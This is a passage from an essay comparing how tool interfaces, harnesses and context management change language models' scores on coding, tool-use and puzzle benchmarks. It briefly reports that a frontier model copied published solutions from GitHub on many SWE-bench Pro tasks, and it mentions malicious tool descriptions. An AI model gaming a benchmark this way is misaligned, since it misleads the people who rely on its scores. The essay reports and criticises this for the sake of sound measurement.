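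Song and colleagues also told the models to use the tools, then analysed only the runs in which a model made a call. In Good's theorem, the option to ignore useless tools protects an ideal decision-maker, and the instruction discouraged the models from taking that option. Leaving out the other runs could also bias the comparison. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones right, with or without tools, but calls tools only on the hard ones. If its score with tools covers only the hard questions and its score without them covers all the questions, the tools will seem harmful even though they have no effect. Song and colleagues say that they compared identical tasks, but they don't say whether they left the same questions out of both scores.

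In *CodeCompass* (2026), a coding agent skipped an MCP tool in 58% of trials, despite instructions to call it before editing any file. The agent scored 80.2% in trials without the tool and 99.5% in trials with it. But it skipped the tool in all 30 trials of one type of task, so the two scores cover different mixtures of tasks.

Song and colleagues also wrote 160 requests that did need a tool, such as questions about today's weather or a small company. GPT-4 made a suitable call in only 10% of its first replies and 34% after a follow-up message, while Llama-4 always made one. Qwen-2.5 made a suitable call in 53% of its first replies when the request didn't mention tools, but in only 6% when the request told it to use them. This odd result suggests that small changes in wording had a large effect. The study supports a narrower claim than its headline, which is that most of the models do worse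 when researchers push them to look up material for questions they can already answer.

### Tool-space interference

In September 2025, Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* introduced the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable individually make a system less effective when they are present together. In its example, adding a GitHub server to Magentic-One gives the system three ways to work with a project on GitHub: the website, terminal commands and the new server. If one agent switches to another branch (a separate version of the code) in the browser, the terminal stays on the old branch, and a second agent may edit the wrong version of the files even though every tool has worked correctly.

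The researchers checked how common the conditions for such trouble are by collecting 1,470 servers from two public registries and writing a program that started each server, listed its tools and tried to call them. They found 775 tools whose names clashed with another tool's. The most common name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. Some software reports an error when two connected tools have the same name, and other software adds the server's name to each tool's name. That makes the names unique, but the model may still have to choose between web_search, search_web and google_search with little to distinguish them.

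Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. OpenAI's limit at the time was 128 tools. Results varied even more in length. Half of the tools returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but 16 returned more than 128,000, GPT-4o's entire context window. The longest averaged 557,766 tokens, more than even GPT-5's 400,000-token window. Shorter results can also add up, and 25 tools would fill GPT-5's window within ten calls.

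Error messages were often poor. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to check 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors, and it classified 3,536 of them as describing an error. One search tool failed with the message "error: job". Another returned a message to retry with "0 or fewer IDs". A model has little chance of working out what to do next from such messages.

A server's developer usually can't know which model will read the tool descriptions, and advice on writing them may suit one model but not another. OpenAI recommends including examples of correct calls but warns that they may hurt reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that such examples raised Claude's accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. A developer can't follow both pieces of advice in a single description.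 Ngo objected to human-specified interfaces, and this disadvantage of them is worse here because the people specifying the interface don't know which model will use it.

The survey shows that the conditions for interference are common, but it didn't measure how much they reduce accuracy. It also counted every server once, so an abandoned hobby project had the same weight as a popular product. Many of the most popular servers require a login, so the researchers couldn't fully test them.

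### Accuracy as the number of tools grows

The most detailed curve for recent models comes from a workplace assistant with 584 tools for email, writing, scheduling and similar jobs. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) gave three models some or all of these tools and recorded which ones they chose for each request. When the request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", the models scored above 90% however many tools they had. The table covers requests that didn't name one, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". The shortlist in the last column contains the 20 tools that a search ranked closest to the request.

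| Model | 120 tools | 325 tools | 584 tools | 584 tools, with a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.1 | 48.7 | 42.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.4 | 50.4 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.8 | 57.0 | 45.9 | 55.9 |

The scores are F1, which combines two measures. Precision P is the share of the model's chosen tools that were valid, and recall R is the share of the valid tools that it chose. Then

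F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

This measure exaggerates the harm. Suppose Gmail and Outlook can both send the message and the model chooses Gmail. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. If the company adds a third email tool and the model makes the same choice, recall falls to 1/3 and F1 to 0.5, although the user gets the same email. The average number of valid tools per request rose from 1.6 on the shortest lists to 3.2 on the full one, so F1 would have fallen even if the models had made no more mistakes.

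Precision doesn't have this problem, and for GPT-5.4 it fell from 68% with 51 tools to 60% with 584. That is a real loss, since having more valid tools should, if anything, make it easier to choose one. But it is much smaller than the fall in recall, from 55% to 37%. With the full list, GPT-5.4 chose at least one valid tool for 69% of the requests. Many of its mistakes came from choosing a general-purpose tool when a specialised one would have been better.

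If Liu's results on long inputs carry over to tools, unrelated tools should do little harm and similar ones should do more. Several studies from 2026 support this. In *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up to 1,500 real tool descriptions, after removing any that overlapped with the task. When GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 received the whole list at once, their success fell only slightly. *RS-Claw* (2026) tested agents that analyse satellite images. When an agent saw the whole list of tools at once, its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added other image-analysis tools, up to 104 in total, but didn't collapse when they added tools from unrelated fields. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), removing irrelevant tools improved results, and removing outdated and overlapping ones improved them further.

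*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) found the opposite. It replaced varying shares of the unneeded tools in a list, from none to all, with imitations that had the same names as real tools on other servers. Accuracy stayed about the same for all five models, and they called the wrong server only about 1% of the time. The imitations may have been easier to reject than a genuine alternative like Outlook. The benchmark is also hard, so the test may have missed a small effect if most failures had other causes. On a strict measure, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 41% of a set of 750 tasks and GPT-5.4 mini only 26%.

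Extra tools can also help. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with only the tools a person had found sufficient for each task, then with more than 220 tools, then with more than 550. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.3%, 62.4% and 44.2%. A version of Qwen3-235B rose from 44.8% to 53.2%, then fell to 31.6%. Lei and colleagues think the extra tools let capable models find solutions that nobody had planned. Qwen's 8-point gain on 250 tasks may be partly luck, but neither model scored lower with 220 tools than with only those it needed.

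Claude may have done much worse with 550 tools because their descriptions took up about 140,000 tokens of its 200,000-token window, leaving it short of space. A shortage of space can't explain why Qwen lost even more points, because its window held 1 million tokens. GPT-5's score fell even further, from 68.1% with the minimal tools to 23.4% with 220. But the researchers had also changed how it called tools, from OpenAI's built-in method to instructions in the prompt, so this drop can't be attributed to the number of tools.

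The number of tools is a crude measure because their descriptions vary so much in length. The descriptions of the 552 tools in *MCPVerse* took about 270 tokens each. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the descriptions of 120 tools for managing a cloud network took more than 166,000 tokens with some models, or about 1,400 each. As the descriptions filled more of the context window, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

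Small models lose more as the number of tools grows. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. Trimming the list to 43 tools raised the score to 59.8%, so the length of the list caused some of the loss, and a developer can reverse that part without changing the model.

### Searching for tools and loading them late

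One remedy is to keep most tool descriptions out of the context window until the model needs them. In Anthropic's version, the developer marks which tools to load later. At first, the context contains only the remaining tools and a search tool. If a task involves GitHub, for example, the model searches for "github", and only the matching tools' full descriptions are added to the context.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the text in the context window at the start of the work from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic also reports that accuracy with large sets of tools rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are the company's November 2025 figures for its own product, and it doesn't say how many tools or tasks the tests included. The newer model gained less, mainly because it was already much better at using the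 full list.

Anthropic suggests adding a sentence to the system prompt that lists the kinds of service available, so that the model knows what it can search for. It also suggests always loading the three to five most-used tools. It says the method is less useful with fewer than ten tools, or when the assistant uses all its tools in every session.

Gillespie and Perry independently tested searching with a shortlist that works much as Drexler proposed in 2019, by comparing vectors for the request and the tools. With all 584 tools, the shortlist raised F1 by 10 to 11 points for the three models. On 1,435 real user requests, which three linguists had labelled by hand, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for GPT-5.1 to 16.5 for GPT-5.4.

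The search can also leave out every valid tool, and then the model has no chance of choosing well. Let a be the chance that the model picks a valid tool from the full list, r the chance that the shortlist contains one, and b the chance that the model then picks it. The search pays when

r × b > a.

With GPT-5.4 and all 584 tools, a was 69%, r was 91% and r × b was 80%, so b was about 88%. The search clearly helped, raising success from 69% to 80%. But a model that picked well from the full list 95% of the time would do worse with this shortlist, because r would limit it to 91% even if it never made a mistake afterwards.

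The search method matters greatly. Gillespie and Perry also tried BM25, a standard method that ranks descriptions by the words they share with the request, giving rare words more weight. It lowered GPT-5.4's score from 42.1% to 32.8%, because the descriptions of many workplace tools use similar words. OpenAI's own tool search, in which the model looks through groups of related tools, reached 50.3%. Anthropic also offers BM25, but the BM25 result may not apply to its product, because Gillespie and Perry searched once with the user's words, whereas Claude writes its own search terms and can try again.

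Even a perfect search wouldn't remove all the errors. When Gillespie and Perry gave GPT-5.4 every valid tool and filled the remaining places on the shortlist at random, its F1 still fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the full list of tools grew. Part of that drop comes from the growing number of valid tools, but the model also confuses similar ones. Merging duplicate tools or asking the user which email account to use might help more than a better search.

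Zheng and colleagues compared four systems that list every tool at the start with three that let the model search for tools. With GPT-5.1, the full list gave better results, even with many irrelevant tools added. With GPT-5.4, the two approaches did about equally well on ordinary tasks, and searching did better when there were many irrelevant tools. Searching takes extra steps, which GPT-5.4, the stronger model, seems to have handled better. Searching also made GPT-5.4 less vulnerable to malicious tools, probably because a harmful description has no effect if the model never reads it.

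### Calling tools from code

Searching for tools reduces the space that their descriptions take up in the model's context, but the tools' results can take up even more. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a user asking an assistant to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a customer's record. With ordinary calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again in the next call. This could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes copying the text. If the model instead writes a short program that fetches the transcript and saves it to the record, the text never enters its context.

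A program can also do calculations before returning results to the model. Suppose a manager asks which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests each person's expenses, receives up to 2,000 lines and adds them up itself. If it instead writes a loop that fetches the expenses, adds them up and compares each total with the limit, the model receives only two or three names.

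Anthropic reports that this cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on one test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another. The accuracy gains are modest and, again, reported by the company itself. Anthropic elsewhere gives a much larger saving, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but that figure is from a worked example, and much of the saving comes from loading tool descriptions late.

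The limit is the same as with the restaurant bill. The model writes the program before it has seen the data, so it can't react to anything unexpected in them. For example, one employee may be over budget because of a flight that a director approved, with a note next to the expense. A model reading the lines might notice the note, but a program that only adds up the amounts will discard it. Anthropic advises against the method when the model should see and reason about all of the intermediate results. The model could also print a few lines before writing the program, though this adds a step.

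There is less independent evidence on calling tools from code than on searching. In the study of coding agents described earlier, removing every tool except one that runs code reduced costs for Codex but not for Claude, so the savings may depend on the model and its harness. The programmer Simon Willison goes further than Anthropic suggests and no longer uses MCP with coding agents at all, because he finds ordinary command-line programs more effective (Willison, 2025, *Code execution with MCP*). This is one expert's experience with coding agents, which can already run commands. An assistant in a web browser may have no way to reach a calendar without MCP.

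### Changing servers and misleading errors

The best models now use real servers fairly well. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), whose tasks often involve several servers, the top three models passed between 78.2% and 82.2% of tasks. The benchmark doesn't compare these models with and without their tools, so its scores don't measure how much the tools add to the models' capability.

A server's owner can rename a tool or change its inputs at any time, which may break a combination that worked last month. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested models on successive versions of the same servers. The score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 for GPT-5.4 and from 7.22 to 6.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 started at about the same level but its score fell much less, so a strong model can cope with at least some of these changes.

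Many MCP servers also pass on error messages written for human programmers, a problem that was worse for more capable agents. When a login expires, for example, the message may contain an instruction to run a command in a terminal. An agent that can only call the server's tools can't do this, even though one of those tools may renew the login. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers. Of these, 949 included instructions for what the caller should do next, and half of those instructions depended on something about the caller that the server couldn't observe.

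Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models on tasks in which a login expired. When the message recommended a terminal command, the agents recovered in only 45% of the tasks. The command lowered recovery by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 69 for GPT-6 Astra, a newer and stronger model. The drop was probably larger for GPT-6 Astra because it follows instructions more faithfully, including bad ones. Replacing the command with the name of the login tool raised recovery to 84%. If the server's developer doesn't fix the message, the agent's developer can use a short prompt to delete the advice before the model reads it. This raised recovery to 82%.

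## The same model behind different interfaces

Xu and Wu changed only the wording of an error message, so the improvement they found came from the interface rather than the model. Most of the evidence from such comparisons is from programming, where a model has to navigate many files, and puzzle games, where it has to remember what it has worked out.

### SWE-agent and the plain command line

Programmers often control a computer through a command line, or shell, where they type a command and the computer prints the result. A language model can use a shell directly because everything in it is text, but *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found that models struggled with it. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file. A model had to rewrite the whole file or use a terse text-replacement utility, and neither method showed it the result.

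Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a set of commands for models. Suppose a bug is on line 404 of a file with 3,093 lines. The model searches for a word from the bug report and gets a short list of matches. If there are more than 50, SWE-agent shows none and prompts the model to narrow the search. When the model opens the file, SWE-agent displays 100 numbered lines and a count of the lines above and below them. To make a change, the model gives the first line, the last line and the new text. A linter, a program that checks code for errors such as a missing bracket, then inspects the edit. If the edit introduced an error, SWE-agent discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. Otherwise, SWE-agent displays the changed lines.

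On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with the shell alone. The paper's introduction gives a larger gain of 10.7 points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked demonstration. The gain is 7.0 points if both have the demonstration and 9.0 if neither does.

The researchers then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time.

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved (%) |
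|---|---|
| None | 18.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Full output of all earlier commands stays in context | 15.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent did no better than the plain shell, even though it still had its own search and file viewer. Search commands that showed one match at a time, as many editors for humans do, led to worse results than having no search commands. Unlike a person, who skims a few matches and stops, GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or context window.

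Each task is a third of a percentage point here, so a 3-point difference is only nine tasks, and the smaller effects may be chance. There is some further evidence for the linter. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Part of that drop must be because difficult edits fail more often in the first place.

### Agents with only a shell

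Two members of the SWE-agent team later took the opposite approach, with an agent of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a shell (Lieret and Jimenez 2026, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*). They report that Gemini 3 Pro used it to solve 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs that people had checked for clear instructions and fair tests. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with the same agent.

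These scores suggest that strong models need less help from an interface. They don't show that a bare shell is the better interface, because they come from different models and tasks than SWE-agent's 18%. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, GPT-4o's reported scores ranged from 23.2% with SWE-agent to 38.8% with Agentless. Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 while keeping mini-swe-agent raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%.

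However, SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because some of its tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems in training. The second fault is especially a problem for comparing interfaces, because a model that has memorised a fix doesn't need help finding the bug. A bare shell will therefore look better than it would on unfamiliar software.

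Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier benchmark and cut off the agents' internet access. They then ran three open models on the remaining 642 tasks with mini-swe-agent and two other harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, which add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) |
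|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The harness made almost no difference to the two stronger models' accuracy, but their scores were so high that there was little room for a difference, and the models may still remember some of the public repairs. Inkling, the weakest of the three, failed nearly twice as often with Pi as with OpenCode (15.9% against 8.4%). The number of tools doesn't explain this, because Inkling also did better with the bare shell than with Pi.

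Dan and colleagues also calculate that the choice of harness explains 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeds, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. Those shares apply to three models that can all solve most of the tasks. Including a weak model would have raised the share explained by the choice of model, and possibly the share explained by the harness too.

The harness had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with every harness. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger gap. In their tests of two models on 50 command-line tasks, the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although their pass rates differed by at most 8 points. I would not rely much on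 the 40-fold figure, because Goose's total for one model works out at about 750 tokens per turn, yet an agent normally sends the model its instructions and the whole conversation at every turn. Goose probably counted its tokens differently, which Vats and Golev mention as a possible contributor to the gap.

Other comparisons show larger effects on accuracy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

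*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also cites gaps of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Some such gaps may come from easier access to the answers rather than from a better interface. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

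Chance also affects scores on small tests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 tasks fell from 66.7% to 40.0% when the researchers changed a harness setting. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% when they repeated a run without changing anything.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent effect of an interface comes from games rather than programming. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid and takes actions in turn, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to learn what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and then plan. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with a typical person, so a model that solves a level with many wasted actions scores lower.

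A game can last for hundreds of steps, and the harness controls what stays in the model's context at each step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness did this in July. The model reasoned privately, chose an action and wrote a brief note. The harness then kept the action and the note but deleted the reasoning. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

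Suppose on turn 12 a model works out that a blue tile rotates a bridge, and presses the tile without writing down why. On turn 13 it can still see that it pressed the tile, but it has to work out the reason again. OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and instead of dropping old messages it used compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

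When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for it with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

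| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Most people quote 62.7% and 99.9%, the best score in each column. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

More reasoning generally helped a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, probably because Astra spent much of its effort in the Standard harness working out things it had already known. The bottom row is harder to explain, because the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning set to "none". If that setting really does switch off private reasoning, the adapter had almost nothing to preserve, so compaction or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the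 history must account for much of the gain. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives scores for the two features separately.

People disagree about whether these features belong to the model. ARC Prize wants to use the same harness for every company and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning and run that way in its products, so the official harness tests them under conditions OpenAI's users don't encounter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But TNW also says the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, which weakens its objection.

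TNW's criticism of how people used the number is better supported. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize says the adapter gives Astra no tools and no information about the games. It preserves only material from the game or from Astra's own work. It therefore seems right to count 99.9% as evidence of what Astra can do, and 62.7% as evidence of what it can do when everything it has learned must fit into its notes. The case is different when a model can run code. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze game and extended it as guards and moving patrols appeared. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter.

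A stronger model can also partly make up for a poor interface, as the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% shows. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. One of them, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing.

### How much of a query the model writes

An interface also determines how the work is divided. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, varied this division with Joern, a program that analyses source code and answers questions in its own query language. A programmer might want to know how user input reaches the database query in a function called processOrder. Narasimhan gave models three ways to find out:

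- The model writes the whole query in Joern's language, with the help of reference notes and examples.
- The model fills in a form in JSON, a common format for labelled values. It enters the type of question, where the data starts and where it ends, and ordinary code turns the form into a query.
- The model calls a set of five analysis tools, for up to ten steps, and writes an answer from their results.

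The table gives the share of correct results on 20 tasks, each run three times.

| Model | Whole query (%) | Form (%) | Tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | Excluded |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |

(Technical failures spoiled most of Llama 3.3 70B's runs with tools.)

The form worked best for every model. Joern's query language is rare, so little of it was in the models' training data, and the form let them specify a query without writing in that language. The gain was largest on questions about how data flows through a program, for which the form has fields for the start and end of the flow. Qwen 72B went from 33.3% to 71.4% on these questions.

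The small models gained less because they often filled in the form incorrectly. Only 65.0% of Qwen 7B's attempts and 53.3% of Llama 8B's ran a query. Of those, 54% and 66% gave the right result, about as good as the large models. The attempts that ran may have been on easier tasks, but the small models' main problem seems to have been the format rather than the question.

The study is small, and its design favours the form. Narasimhan wrote the code behind the form to cover all 20 tasks, much as SCOPE's designers generated problems to suit their fixed operations. A question with no matching field in the form would score zero. Repeating each task three times adds little, because the models ran at a setting that makes their output nearly the same each time, so a 15-point lead amounts to about three tasks. The poor results with tools may also be due more to the models than to the tools. All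 four models date from 2024, before developers trained models heavily for long series of tool calls. Scoring was also stricter with tools, because the model had to write out the final answer itself. When Narasimhan accepted partly matching answers, Qwen 72B's score with tools rose to 35.0%, still well behind the form.

### Forced output formats

Narasimhan's form improved results, but an earlier paper, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), reports that forcing models to answer in a strict format such as JSON could hinder their reasoning. Looser formats generally did better on reasoning tasks, though JSON improved classification, where the model only has to choose a label.

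The strictest way to force a format is constrained decoding. At each step, software rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

p′(w) = p(w) / (sum of p(v) over all allowed tokens v).

The friend who drank no wine owes 28.48. In this example with invented probabilities, the format has a single field for the amount, and each amount is one token. Without the format, the model would start by explaining its calculation with probability 0.7, write 37.48 with probability 0.2 and write 28.48 with probability 0.1. The format rules out the explanation, so the probability of the wrong answer, 37.48, rises to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. If the model could work through the bill first, it might nearly always reach 28.48.

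A JSON format would avoid this if it put a field for the working before the field for the answer. So the harm may come from making the model commit to an answer too early rather than from the format itself. Later in 2024, .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the paper's prompts were to blame. It reran some of the tests and reported that structured output did slightly better than free text. The company has an interest in that result, but the explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a tool-calling format did Qwen3-4B almost no harm when it left room to reason.

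Small models may still perform worse when they have to follow a format while solving a problem, as Narasimhan's did. A format that applies only to the final answer should do little harm to recent models that reason privately before they answer. The problem returns if the interface removes that reasoning, as a forced tool call does on some Claude models.

### Properties of a good interface

An interface should preserve the model's conclusions and drop raw output first, because the model can usually print a file again but can recover a lost conclusion only by working it out again. SWE-agent did better when it shortened old material (18.0% against 15.0% with the full history). It reduced old command output to a single line but kept the record of the model's plans and actions. On ARC-AGI-3, discarding old material hurt the performance of ARC Prize's official harness, which kept the model's actions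 but deleted the reasoning behind them. Loading tool descriptions late and calling tools from code save space in a similar way.

Feedback should show the model what its last action did, in as few words as possible. GPT-4 Turbo got too little feedback when the shell printed nothing after an edit, and too much when it was shown a whole file. The best amount probably depends on the model. Today's models do well with a bare shell partly because they check their own work. In Dan and colleagues' runs, all three models had roughly double the odds of success when they tested the code after their last edit, whichever harness they used. This is only a correlation, and a stuck agent may never get as far as testing, but it suggests that models can now get for themselves some of the feedback that SWE-agent's linter had to supply.

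Familiar formats help because the model has less to learn from the prompt. JSON worked better than Joern's query language for this reason, and OpenAI's models did better when the harness handled their reasoning the same way as in training. Familiarity isn't enough by itself, though. GPT-4 Turbo did better with commands that were new to it than with the familiar shell, because the new commands took fewer steps and displayed the result.

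A narrow format can prevent mistakes, but it has to let the model reason before answering and then express its answer. Joern's form met both conditions for the 20 questions it was built for. A shell can express almost anything, so it is a better choice when nobody knows in advance what the model will need to do.
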